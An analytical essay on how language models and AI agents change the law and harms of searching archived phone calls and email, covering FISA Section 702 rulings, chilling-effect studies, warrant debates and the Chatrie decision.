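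This case also shows how Posner's version of the second premise differs from Tokson's. Posner relies on software not being sentient, which is irrelevant to a woman who can't board her flight. Tokson's version depends on an observer's ability to judge people and impose sanctions, and a program connected to a no-fly list can do something close enough to both.

Finally, suppose a language model can answer any question about the archive. An officer with access could ask which of the town's councillors are having affairs, or what his neighbours say about him. On the exposure argument, the councillors lose nothing until he asks, and then only what the answer reveals. On the argument from power, they lost something when the agency connected the model to the archive. The first view leads to rules about what officers may ask, and the second to rules about what an agency may keep and index. Rules about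 questions were easier to rely on when each question took an analyst days to answer, because there were fewer questions to check.

### Where the surveillance court drew the line

In 2023 the NSA asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews the agencies' Section 702 rules, to approve a new distinction between "processing" communications and querying them. According to the Texas note, processing covers any action necessary to turn collected information into an intelligible form, and any action a machine initiates to "identify, curate, label, or organize" the information.

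The definition of processing excludes any action that presents information for human inspection. It also excludes any action that, without human inspection, produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

*Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives labelling and indexing as examples of processing. It adds that in many cases an analyst can't query the data until software has processed it. Transcribing a call seems to be processing too, since it makes speech searchable.

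The distinction between querying and processing matters because an analyst who runs a query must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, avoid overly broad terms and record a justification based on facts. The NSA could process data without following those requirements, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which summarises court cases. Congress's definition of a query, however, contains no exception for processing.

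The court approved the change. It reasoned that a query essentially involves retrieving something, and that privacy concerns arise when someone divulges or uses an American's information. By that reasoning, labelling a call does not raise a privacy concern by itself. The court also considered a classified NSA system that automatically extracts smaller datasets from a larger one. Analysts still had to run a proper query to see anything in the smaller datasets, which were less likely to contain Americans' information. Automatic sorting may therefore sometimes protect people, much as Posner claimed.

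But the court didn't accept that only people can intrude. It warned that automated analysis could "significantly disadvantage U.S. persons" without anyone inspecting their communications, citing the no-fly list as an example. This part of the ruling applies whether a person or an algorithm uses the information. The court therefore adopted Posner's view for machines that only sort communications but rejected it for machines that act on what they find.

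In April 2024 the court approved a classified CIA system. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications* quotes the system's purpose as helping staff "review large volumes of information efficiently". According to the Texas note, the system mines and processes communications as they arrive. Analysts can include its results when they run a query, and it returns only information related to the query's terms. ODNI (2024) summarises the ruling as finding that the system processes information without involving a query.

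The CIA's rules, unlike the NSA's, had no exception for processing, and the CIA didn't add one. The court extended its 2023 reasoning to the new system anyway. The definition began with one agency but now looks more like the court's general reading of the statute.

The court judged processing less intrusive than human review but, as the Texas note observes, didn't explain why. Its conclusion also depends on the agencies following the query rules, because only those rules keep the labelled calls from being used. There is reason to doubt that the agencies have always followed them. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns for a warrant requirement, describes a "filtering" tool that let FBI staff search Section 702 data for Americans without recording reasons or getting approval. The FBI didn't count these searches as queries. Justice Department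 overseers learned of the tool in August 2024, and the department reported that it had deactivated the tool in early 2025.

Another opinion, from March 2026, reportedly found that the FBI, NSA and CIA had similar tools, but the government hasn't released it. EPIC sued for a copy on 24 November. An ordinary filter was evidently enough to make sorting calls hard to distinguish from searching them.

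### The observability test

The Texas note tries to supply the missing explanation. It proposes that a court first ask whether an automated system makes protected information observable. A system that does deserves closer legal scrutiny than one that only prepares information for a search that a person may run later.

The note pictures the software as a closed sphere. Nothing inside is observable from outside, so labelling and indexing there affect nobody. However, information needs a justification each time it enters or leaves. Collection moves a call into the sphere, and a query moves it out. "Observable" includes anything that people can perceive or interact with, so adding a woman to a no-fly list counts as information leaving the sphere, even if no official ever learns why the software did it.

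The note's observability test improves on Posner's approach because it handles the no-fly list without inventing a human reader and doesn't require courts to decide whether software has a mind. According to the note, observability only determines whether the monitoring warrants legal scrutiny, and a court must still decide whether the search was reasonable.

Kerr's article, which also relies on human observation, lists AI queries among its applications, but the Texas note reports that Kerr exempts them from the analysis because the models are black boxes. The exemption makes sense for a test based on filter settings. An analyst can state exactly what the filter "calls from this number in March" does, but nobody can do the same for a language model told to find suspicious calls, so it is hard to work out what the model reveals by not flagging a caller. According to the note, its own test avoids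 this problem because it considers only what crosses the boundary.

The European Court of Human Rights treats intrusion as beginning when communications are collected and increasing at each later stage.

### Unread summaries and agents that choose their own searches

The observability test works best if the software inside the sphere only stores and organizes communications. But language models can do most of an analyst's reading there. Suppose software goes through ten years of calls and writes a one-page profile of every caller, covering debts, illnesses, friendships and political opinions, and nobody opens the profiles. By the observability test, the agency has done nothing that needs extra scrutiny, though it now holds a file on everyone in the archive.

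The test does apply once an analyst asks for the Ohio sister's page, but the request counts as one crossing, the same as retrieving a single call. As in the rap sheet case, the compiled page can reveal far more than any one record. A court could repair the test by weighing how much an answer reveals, as Kerr proposes for ordinary filters. It would then find that most of the damage depended on work done before the query, where the surveillance court sees little to worry about.

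Agents, which are programs that plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, raise a harder problem. Suppose an analyst tells an agent to find out who finances a smuggling network. The agent searches the archive and uses what it reads to choose its next search. After running 400 searches and reading 9,000 calls, it returns a page with three names. It also read the sisters' conversation because of a remark about a loan, ran six more searches on the father's bank, and then dropped the matter.

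The NSA's definition and the observability test seem to give different results for these detours. No public ruling applies either to an agent, so the table is an interpretation.

| What the software does | NSA's 2023 definition | Observability test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes and labels every call | Processing | No extra scrutiny |
| Writes profiles that nobody opens | Probably processing, unless writing them counts as "affirmative use" | No extra scrutiny |
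| Shows an analyst one profile | Not processing; the query rules apply | Scrutiny |
| Puts a caller on a no-fly list | Not processing | Scrutiny |
| Reads calls to choose its own next search | Probably not processing, since it uses information for intelligence analysis | No extra scrutiny until it reports |

In the last row, the definition gives more protection than the test that is supposed to explain it. An agent that reads one call and decides to look for another is using information for intelligence analysis, and the definition doesn't count that as processing, even if no person inspects anything. Each of the 400 searches might then need its own justification. The government could answer that they are all part of the analyst's original request, because the court has described everything from a query's terms to the retrieval as a single action. But that description fits a search whose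 terms the analyst chose, and here the agent chose the terms for 399 of the 400 searches.

The Texas note expects the law to keep agents out of this work. An analyst has to justify a query before seeing the data, and the note doubts that current AI can do this and concludes that people must remain "the sole drivers" of surveillance. This is probably too optimistic, because a language model can easily write a plausible, factual reason before each search, such as that the last call mentioned a loan from a bank in Lyon. The note does allow for an AI that can give its reasons without first consulting the protected database. An agent's first search might qualify, but later ones wouldn't, because their reasons come from calls it has already read.

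A supervisor could require the agent to log every search and the reason for it, then check a sample, but some of these checks would expose people. To judge whether the six searches about the father's bank were justified, the supervisor would have to open the sisters' call, which no person other than the sisters had heard.

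## What people lose when any conversation can be searched

Making conversations searchable can cause four harms: self-censorship, leverage over individuals, exposure of groups and the reuse of old conversations. Self-censorship happens only when people know or suspect that they are being monitored. The Ohio sister, for example, may stop mentioning her father's debts on the phone if she learns that an agency can search her calls by topic. The other three harms can happen in secret. An official may find out about the debts and use them against the family even if she never learns that her calls can be searched. Researchers have mostly measured self-censorship, since web traffic and surveys can't reveal secret blackmail.

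### Self-censorship

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid doing something lawful because they fear it will count against them. They may fear prosecution, embarrassment, or an official labeling them a troublemaker.

Callers could once assume that nobody would bother to listen. Automated review removes that reassurance and makes it harder to be careful. A caller who thinks an agency searches for "bomb" can avoid the word, but nobody knows exactly what a language model will flag, so a cautious caller has to avoid whole subjects.

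Much of the evidence centers on June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted monthly visits from January 2012 to August 2014 to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The subjects came from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them.

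Visits fell immediately by more than 30%. Two conflicts in Gaza had caused huge spikes in visits to the article on Hamas, and excluding that article, they fell by 24%. Visits to the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month, but after the leaks they fell by about 26,000 a month. Penney also looked at the 30 articles whose subjects raised the most privacy concerns in a survey of 415 internet users, and at several comparison groups.

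| Wikipedia articles | Immediate change in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | −24% | Yes |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive of these | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

The size of the chilling effect depends heavily on which articles are used for comparison. Traffic to the 30 sensitive articles fell 24 percentage points more than traffic to the infrastructure articles, but only 7 points more than traffic to the articles on security agencies. The second gap widens to 18 points after correcting for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's.

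The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's method but points out that the counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That gradual move can't explain a sudden drop, but it may explain part of the decline over the following year. Students who later extended the data to 2019 found that the earlier upward trend had returned. They also found no clear effect in five other languages, though they had to combine two sets of traffic data that don't match well. The evidence for a drop in 2013 is much better than the evidence for a permanent one.

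*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) made a similar comparison using 282 Google search terms in eleven countries. It found a fall in privacy-sensitive searches, which Penney puts at 5%. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, calls it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, but says there was a small, definite change. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, searches recovered after a few months.

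Some people may have protected themselves by moving those searches elsewhere rather than giving them up. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, summarises a study that found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose strongly from June 2013.

None of this traffic data covers private conversations, but a 2015 Pew Research Center survey included questions about phone calls. Strategic Study India (2016) reports that 87% of American adults in that survey had heard of the leaks, and that about a third of those said they had changed their phone or internet habits. For example, 14% said they were talking more in person instead of by phone. The Intercept (2016) cites a survey by the writers' organisation PEN America in which one in six writers said they had curbed what they wrote. Both surveys rely on people's own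 accounts.

### What experiments add

An experiment can establish cause more reliably, because researchers choose at random whom to remind of surveillance. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) asked 5,025 people in Kazakhstan about sensitive political subjects. Telling some of them that the government might be able to see their online activity raised the share who chose "prefer not to answer" by 3.3 percentage points. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else. *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a summary of the study, adds that the reminder had no effect on a harmless question about working hours, so it didn't simply make people wary of the survey.

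Karpa also told some people that encryption protected their answers, but this assurance made no measurable difference. If that holds elsewhere, a government that builds a searchable archive may not be able to restore frank conversation just by promising to use the archive carefully.

In Switzerland, a democracy with strong data protection law, Festic and colleagues sent 827 internet users 19 news stories over six weeks. Each story had a version about the tracking of personal data and a version without it, and participants saw one of the two at random. The tracking version lowered people's comfort with sharing an opinion online by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information by 13% and disclosing it by 23%. But people who happened to see more of the tracking versions were not consistently less comfortable overall than people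 who saw fewer.

The tracking stories made people feel only 0.04 points more watched, so they may have worked partly because they were more alarming. In one case, some participants read about a new abortion ban, while others read about women deleting period-tracking apps for fear of how their data might be used under such a ban.

Other studies in Festic and colleagues' review found no effect or a more complicated one. Teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. In Hong Kong, researchers found no direct chilling effect on expression after the national security law. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but their fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully and become more politically engaged. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and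 Latzer, 2026) says that effects in this field tend to be small.

None of these experiments tested AI review of private conversations, and recent work on that question is mostly theoretical. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who weigh their wish to dissent against the chance and severity of punishment. In the model, when surveillance is perfect, the boldest people defy the authorities and everyone else censors themselves. The paper cites the drop in Wikipedia traffic as an illustration, but a single example can't show that the model is right.

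Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) argues that social control is often the real aim of AI monitoring. It quotes Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, saying that "citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording and reporting." The quote shows what one powerful supplier expects, but it isn't evidence that people will behave that way.

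### Do people mind software less than a human listener?

Experiments comparing software and human audiences have had mixed results. In a 2014 study led by Gale Lucas, people answered personal questions from an animated on-screen interviewer. Those who believed software controlled it were less afraid to reveal things about themselves than those who believed a person did. This fits Matthew Tokson's finding that internet users distinguish sharply between the two.

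In 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek found that people felt they had less autonomy when an algorithm monitored their performance than when a human did, and they complained more. The difference shrank when the monitoring was meant to help them improve rather than judge them.

A plausible explanation is that people mind software less when they think it only monitors them, and more when it evaluates them and they can't contest the result. If so, reactions to automated review of calls will depend on what people think happens after a call is flagged. A caller who expects the software to discard family talk may relax, while one who has heard of people losing a visa over a misread joke may say less than she would if a person were monitoring the call.

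### Leverage over individuals

An official who knows about a councillor's affair can demand a vote in return for silence. An official can also choose an opponent, look for an offence, and prosecute it while ignoring the same offence in friends. Both tactics require a damaging fact and a way to use it.

Forty-three veterans and reservists of Israel's Unit 8200 publicly refused in 2014 to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. Some said the unit collected details of innocent people's affairs, illnesses, money troubles and sexual orientation, which Israeli intelligence could use to pressure those people into becoming informers.

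Looking for such facts without a lead was expensive when people had to listen to the calls. Someone who talks for 300 minutes a month spends 600 hours on the phone in ten years, and paying a person $50 an hour to listen to those calls would cost $30,000. At the software prices used earlier, transcribing and summarising them would cost about $120, and having a small model reread the transcripts to answer another question would cost less than a dollar. An official who controls an archive could therefore look for weaknesses in every member of a parliament, including members who haven't yet caused any trouble.

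False alarms are much less of a problem for an official searching for damaging secrets than for one searching for terrorists, because a great many people have something they would hate a spouse, employer or tax inspector to hear. The official also needs only one usable secret per person, and can confirm it by listening to the call.

### Exposure of groups

Journalists, lawyers and organisers can do their work only if others can talk to them safely. If those conversations can be searched, a source may lose a job, a client may reveal the defence to the prosecution, and an organiser's contacts may all become suspects. One careless person can expose the others. A source might use an encrypted app with a journalist, for example, and then tell a brother about the conversation on an ordinary phone.

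Call records have long helped investigators find sources, because they show who called a newsroom. By searching the content of conversations, investigators can also find sources who never contacted a newsroom by phone. An analyst could search for officials who described a secret report before it was published or, as Schneier suggests, take something a person did and check whether anyone told them to do it. When people had to do the listening, an agency would first have needed a short list of suspects.

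Lawyers and journalists were already changing how they worked before the Snowden leaks. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), several told the Supreme Court that they had to travel abroad to hold sensitive conversations in person. As Penney recounts, the Court treated such harms as "self-inflicted" because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government would intercept their calls.

Automated review could protect some of these conversations, because software can recognise a lawyer's number and delete the call before anyone hears it. But the same software could instead pick out those calls if someone changed its instructions.

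Organisers are especially exposed because they have to talk to strangers. Schneier and Cohn write in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026) that US immigration authorities already use mass surveillance against protesters. Ball describes a hypothetical scenario in which the FBI goes further by running hundreds of AI personas, which spend months building up a posting history and then join the encrypted group chats where people plan protests. Police have long used undercover officers, but each officer can maintain only a few false identities. Ball argues that existing models could carry out the scenario.

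### Old conversations, new purposes

A conversation can become dangerous years later if the law, the government or the speaker's position changes. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons, and the German occupiers then used them to find Jews.

Old recordings used to be safer than old registers because someone had to listen to them again to answer a new question. Analysts' notes covered only what had seemed important at the time. Software can reread the transcripts quickly, so a new government could ask questions that nobody had thought of when the agency made the recordings. By then it is too late for the callers to be careful about what they say, and they may not remember the call well enough to explain it.

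In 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and records of periods and pregnancies became potential evidence in some states. Daoust-Braun and colleagues cite a study that found fewer views of Wikipedia articles on period-tracking apps after the ruling. But the share of women using the apps rose from 37% to 45%, according to Public Health Post's *Period Apps After Dobbs*. Evidently, many women either thought the apps were worth the risk or didn't consider it.

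Interviewed about a new book on chilling effects, Penney worries that people expect a digital profile to follow them for life, and that this expectation is changing "the baseline of how we live" (Citizen Lab, *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, 2026). Before-and-after studies would miss much of such a change because it would happen gradually and affect the comparison groups too.

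### People knew, and mostly carried on

The period-app figures support a broader doubt about whether mass collection seriously damages free expression. Ball, who reported on the Snowden leaks for the Guardian, writes that the world "largely shrugged" after some initial outrage. Serious damage would likely have caused more than a 5% dip in some Google searches.

This is a good reason to reject claims that surveillance has already silenced whole democracies, but it has very little bearing on blackmail or exposed sources, since those harms don't require anyone to change their behaviour. A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. In Kazakhstan, reminding people of surveillance most affected those who followed foreign media, who were generally the most willing to express political opinions. If one official in a thousand decides not to report a minister's crime, no traffic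 graph will show it, but the public may never learn of the crime.

People who carry on as usual may still mind being monitored. Reason describes an experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff in which people who thought online surveillance was necessary still became less likely to comment, even when they believed most people agreed with them.

People may also have stayed calm because they correctly guessed that nobody was listening. Ball says Londoners ignore cameras partly because no one watches the footage. Their calm may not last once software monitors all of it, though people could get used to that too.

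### Would openness in both directions work better?

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that letting citizens watch the people who watch them protects them better than secrecy does. He imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, anyone can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin thinks cameras will spread whatever the law says, and that privacy rules will mostly restrain ordinary people while the powerful evade them. He expects some privacy to survive, because people could catch anyone who spied on them at home.

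Schneier objected in 2008 that the same information is worth more to someone who already has power. If a police officer demands your identity card, you gain little by seeing the officer's in return, because only the officer can make an arrest. The problem is worse with private calls. The sisters would gain nothing from hearing an intelligence chief's family arguments, and giving everyone access to the archive would also let stalkers and employers search it.

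Brin's argument works much better for official conduct than for private conversation. An agency could publish how many searches it runs and let independent inspectors examine the log, without publishing the calls themselves. This openness would make it riskier for officials to seek leverage over people. But it wouldn't protect people from a government that is happy for everyone to know what it does to its opponents.

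### Are bad governments the real problem?

Another objection is that tyrants oppressed people long before computers, and a decent government can use powerful tools safely. On this view, citizens should worry about elections and courts instead of software, and banning the tools would mainly deprive good governments of a way to prevent attacks. Schneier and Cohn answer that the national security agencies have never provided a full cost-benefit analysis of mass surveillance. But a lack of published evidence doesn't show that the programmes are useless.

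An archive of calls and email outlasts the government that collected it, so a decent government that records everything saves years of work for a successor that may not be decent. Monitoring tools also affect how badly a government can behave, because they determine how many people have to cooperate with it.

Software that transcribes and sorts calls needs far fewer people who know what it is doing than human monitoring does, so fewer people can object. Any of the Stasi's postal inspectors could have refused, worked slowly or warned a neighbour. Katharine Gun, a translator at Britain's GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegates before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Snowden was a contractor, and the 43 objectors from Unit 8200 had done the work themselves before refusing to continue. Seth Lazar, a philosopher whom Ball interviewed, says that individual rights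 now survive "solely on the basis of the good fortune of incompetence".

The need for staff was never a reliable safeguard. Most of the Stasi's employees did as they were told for decades, and officials can recruit people who share their aims. Employees also commit abuses on their own. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general listed twelve cases of deliberate misuse over the previous decade, several involving staff who spied on partners or former partners. Replacing listeners with software would prevent some of this if the remaining staff couldn't search freely.

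A few people can carry out a small abuse, but monitoring a whole country used to require thousands to take part and keep quiet. Automation removes much of the need for them. A company can refuse to let its model do this work, as Anthropic has refused to allow domestic bulk surveillance, but a government can run a freely available model on its own machines.

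## United States law on searching stored communications

American law can limit surveillance when an agency collects communications, when someone searches them, when officials use the results, when the government buys data instead of collecting it, and when a company supplies the software. Congress has argued mostly about searches, especially about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the Section 702 archive for information about an American. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but the surveillance continues.

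### Collection since the lapse

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. After two short extensions in the spring, it let the law lapse on 12 June. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* attributes the lapse to some lawmakers' concerns about a nomination to an intelligence post and to long-standing disagreements about reform.

The lapse had little immediate effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a surveillance court order in force on 12 June stays in force until it expires. The court reportedly approved another year of collection in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites a Brennan Center calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Phone and internet companies still have to help, and the court can hold them in contempt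 if they refuse. The court ruled in 2008 that it could enforce directives issued under an earlier surveillance law that had expired.

The Brennan Center was therefore right to reject warnings that surveillance would "go dark" in June. March is the more serious deadline. Without a new law, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. ODNI (2026) estimates 349,823 targets in 2025, 20% more than the year before. No court could examine that many applications carefully, so the government would have to drop most of the targets or find another legal basis for monitoring them.

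In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Cotton and Grassley, asked the government to prepare for Section 702's possible expiry by looking for other methods and, if necessary, drafting an executive order. Relying on an executive order could leave Americans with less protection. Executive Order 12333 already governs much American surveillance abroad, and Just Security notes that it allows bulk collection without a target or court supervision. Under one such programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. An executive order probably couldn't replace all of Section 702, because the government relies on the statute to compel American companies to help. But the case for letting Section 702 expire still depends partly on what the agencies would use instead.

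In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put lives at risk. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that Jim Himes, a Democratic supporter of the programme, also wanted to act before the new Congress convened. Democrats had done well in the midterm elections, and Himes expected a "very different 702" if the vote waited until 2027. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defence bill because members would have little chance to debate or amend the surveillance law. Negotiators had not settled the question as of 18 November, and no later decision appears in the summary published on 4 December.

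A House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend Section 702 unchanged. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would require a warrant for some searches. It would also limit collection by narrowing the range of businesses the government can compel to help. Congress widened that range in 2024 to include service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, though it exempted homes, hotels and restaurants, among others.

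Neither the old law nor a simple extension limits the number of targets. Just Security warns that AI could help the NSA choose many more, which would lead it to collect more of Americans' conversations. Outsiders might not notice the increase, because the NSA has refused to estimate how many of these conversations it already collects.

### Should searching for an American require a warrant?

If the NSA targets a woman in Lyon, agencies call the communications it gathers from her sister in Ohio incidental collection. An analyst may then search the archive for the Ohio sister by name, without a judge's approval, if specific facts give reason to expect that the search will find foreign intelligence. At the FBI, the analyst must also record a justification and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve the search.

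ODNI publishes yearly figures. The FBI's years run from December to November.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| FBI search terms for Americans | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| CIA, NSA and National Counterterrorism Center terms for Americans, used on content | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches for Americans in metadata alone | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

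The FBI's figure for 2022 was 119,383, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), so its searches for Americans fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025. A 2024 reform law accounts for part of the fall. It required analysts to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which FBI systems had once included by default, and it banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. In 2025 the number rose by 34%, though ODNI describes it as having "slightly increased".

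These are counts of different search terms, so an analyst who looks up one email address fifty times adds one to the total. But if the FBI runs a batch of fifty searches and one concerns an American, it counts all fifty. The totals also leave out the searches that FBI staff made with the "filtering" tool.

The debate is mostly about the FBI, but the other three agencies together now use slightly more terms than the FBI does to search the content of communications for Americans. They also have more to search, because the FBI receives the communications of only about 3% of targets, or some 10,600. A warrant rule that applied only to the FBI would leave out about half of the search terms.

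Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, one of the best-known advocates of a warrant requirement, calls the present system a bait and switch because the government avoids individual warrants by assuring the surveillance court that it is targeting only foreigners, and then searches the results for Americans. The FBI would need a judge's approval to tap the Ohio sister's phone, but it needs only its own approval to read her side of the same conversation in the archive. The FBI's record strengthens this argument. According to Just Security, the court found "persistent and widespread" violations, including searches for people arrested during protests and checks on political donors.

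Opponents include Adam Klein, a former chairman of the federal board that oversees privacy in counterterrorism, and many former intelligence officials. They reply that the government already holds these communications lawfully, that going to court takes too long, and that investigators often search to find out whether a lead is worth pursuing. ODNI gives the example of a woman whose name and travel patterns resemble a terrorist's. A quick search can show that she is someone else. If the FBI needed probable cause first, it couldn't run that search and might have to investigate her more slowly and intrusively. Some searches are also meant to help the person concerned, such as the victim of a cyberattack, and the FBI classed 786 of its search terms in 2025 as primarily protective.

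Courts have disagreed about whether the government needs a warrant to search communications it has already lawfully collected. The surveillance court has repeatedly approved rules that allow these searches without one. But in late 2024, a federal judge ruled in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that such a search must be justified separately under the Fourth Amendment and generally requires a warrant. The case involved a New York resident convicted of trying to support terrorists, and the judge refused to exclude the evidence despite her ruling.

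The objection about speed is weaker, because warrant bills usually make exceptions for emergencies and for people who consent. The FBI can already skip advance approval for a batch of searches in an emergency, and ODNI reports that the FBI never did so in 2025. But an in-house lawyer can answer faster than a judge, so a warrant requirement might still cause harmful delay in some cases.

Official claims about the value of Section 702 mostly concern the whole programme. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the government says it draws on Section 702 for over 60% of the president's daily briefing. That is a good reason to keep collecting from foreigners, but it doesn't show how much of that intelligence comes from searching for Americans. The FBI's figures suggest that only 28% to 38% of its searches for Americans return anything.

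That low rate supports a compromise that Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee proposed in 2024 in the SAFE Act bill. Analysts could search without a court's approval, but would need it to read any American's messages that they found. At 2025 levels, the FBI would need approval to read the results of about 2,100 to 2,800 search terms a year, before any exceptions. It could still clear the woman in ODNI's example without approval if the search found nothing.

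The hardest cases would be those in which a search finds messages that the FBI lacks probable cause to read. Some of those messages would be useful, and a warrant rule would keep the FBI from seeing them. The Fourth Amendment already has this drawback in ordinary criminal investigations. The House came very close to accepting it here too in April 2024, when a warrant amendment failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

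### Asking a question without typing a name

An analyst could ask a language model connected to the archive which people in contact with targets in Lyon are short of money. The answer could include the sister in Ohio, even though the analyst never typed her name and didn't know she existed. Just Security argues that using a model this way can get around limits on looking up particular Americans.

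Some rules still apply to the analyst's question. ODNI says that every search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence, whoever it concerns. Congress also defined a query broadly, as using one or more terms to retrieve communications of or about Americans, and a typed question arguably qualifies. But the additional protections for Americans apply only when someone uses a term that identifies an American. In that case, the FBI's approval requirement applies, the Justice Department audits the search, and ODNI adds it to the public total. If an analyst types 300 Americans' names, the total goes up by 300, but it may not change if a model produces the same names in answer to a question.

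A warrant rule could have the same gap. The Congressional Research Service describes the proposal as requiring a warrant for searches that use terms about Americans. If a bill said only that, analysts could avoid the warrant by describing people instead of naming them. They could do this without intending to evade the rule, because asking a question is an easier way to use the software.

Congress could instead apply the rule to what the software shows. An analyst would need a court's approval before the software displayed an American's messages, named the American or described the messages' contents. Without approval, the software could show that it had found twelve relevant conversations, but nothing about the people in them. The rule would have to cover summaries too, because a sentence about the family's debts can reveal as much as the call.

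This rule would be harder to apply than one about typed names because the software would have to work out who is American, and a phone number or email address often doesn't show that. Agencies already apply presumptions when they don't know, and a mistaken presumption would decide whether someone got a judge's protection. An agency also can't show a judge probable cause about a particular person when the purpose of its question is to find out who that person is.

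An audit log would help with either rule, but it would have to record the analyst's question, every search term the model generated and every communication the model opened. The surveillance court's distinction between processing and querying isn't enough, because it doesn't settle whose data an open question retrieves.

### Limits on keeping and using the results

Agencies normally have to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, but can keep it longer if a senior official decides in writing that it serves a foreign-intelligence need. Just Security warns that a model could draft such justifications in enormous numbers. Checking 10,000 drafts at one minute each would take an official about four working weeks, which would make bulk approval tempting. Congress could require an official to read the underlying material, which would limit approvals to what people have time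 to review.

Another rule masks names in intelligence reports. The NSA would normally call the Ohio sister "a U.S. person", and a reader who wanted her name would have to request it and show a need to know. But a model with access to other records might identify her from the bank, the debt and the sister in Lyon, without anyone making a request. To preserve the rule, Congress would have to treat a model's identification of a masked person as a disclosure of the name.

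American intelligence standards also require analysts to document their sources and separate facts from inferences. Just Security doubts that a language model can meet them, because it generates statements from patterns in its training data. This objection is serious for a model answering from memory, but weaker for one that retrieves calls and cites the exact passages, since an analyst can play the recording and check. Just Security accepts that such systems might help but considers them unproven for this work. The government hasn't disclosed whether it uses them. Just Security wants Congress to make agencies show that the rules on keeping, masking and searching communications still work once they use these models.

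### Chatrie and searches of everyone's messages

Police who want someone's email from a company generally get a warrant for that person's account. *Chatrie v. United States* bears on whether they could have the company search everyone's accounts. The government argued that obtaining phone location records was not a search when the records covered only two hours. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on 29 June 2026 by six votes to three, and Justice Kagan, writing for five of the six, gave reasons that could also apply to messages.

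Kagan wrote that police were choosing their two hours from a database of everywhere a user had been. The short window was therefore more of a practical benefit to the police than a limit on their power. She wrote that whether something is a search doesn't depend on what it finds. She also rejected the government's argument that people give up their privacy by letting Google store the records, because people don't share information in any real sense "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Her examples included sending an email.

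Suppose police ask an email company to run a language model over every inbox and return messages that seem to discuss a robbery. On Kagan's reasoning, the police couldn't defend the scan by pointing out that the model returned only six messages, or that the other users' mail was innocent. This counts against the view that the scope of a scan depends only on what it returns. But the police in *Chatrie* received records on every phone in the area, and the Court didn't decide whether people have been searched when a machine scans their data and never reports it.

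The court also did not decide whether the warrant was valid. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 phones. Police then chose nine to follow over a longer period, and finally obtained the names of three users. Chatrie compared the first step to a general warrant, the kind of open-ended authority the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. The government answered that there was good reason to believe Google's database contained useful evidence. If lower courts accept that answer, police could use the same argument to search a database of a billion emails, because any database that large probably contains evidence of some crime.

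Justice Jackson would have gone further than the majority and held that the later steps violated the Fourth Amendment. The warrant gave no criteria for choosing which phones to follow. Police at first asked for more data on all 19 and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Her objection would be stronger if a judge approved the first search of an email archive and an AI agent chose the next 399 searches.

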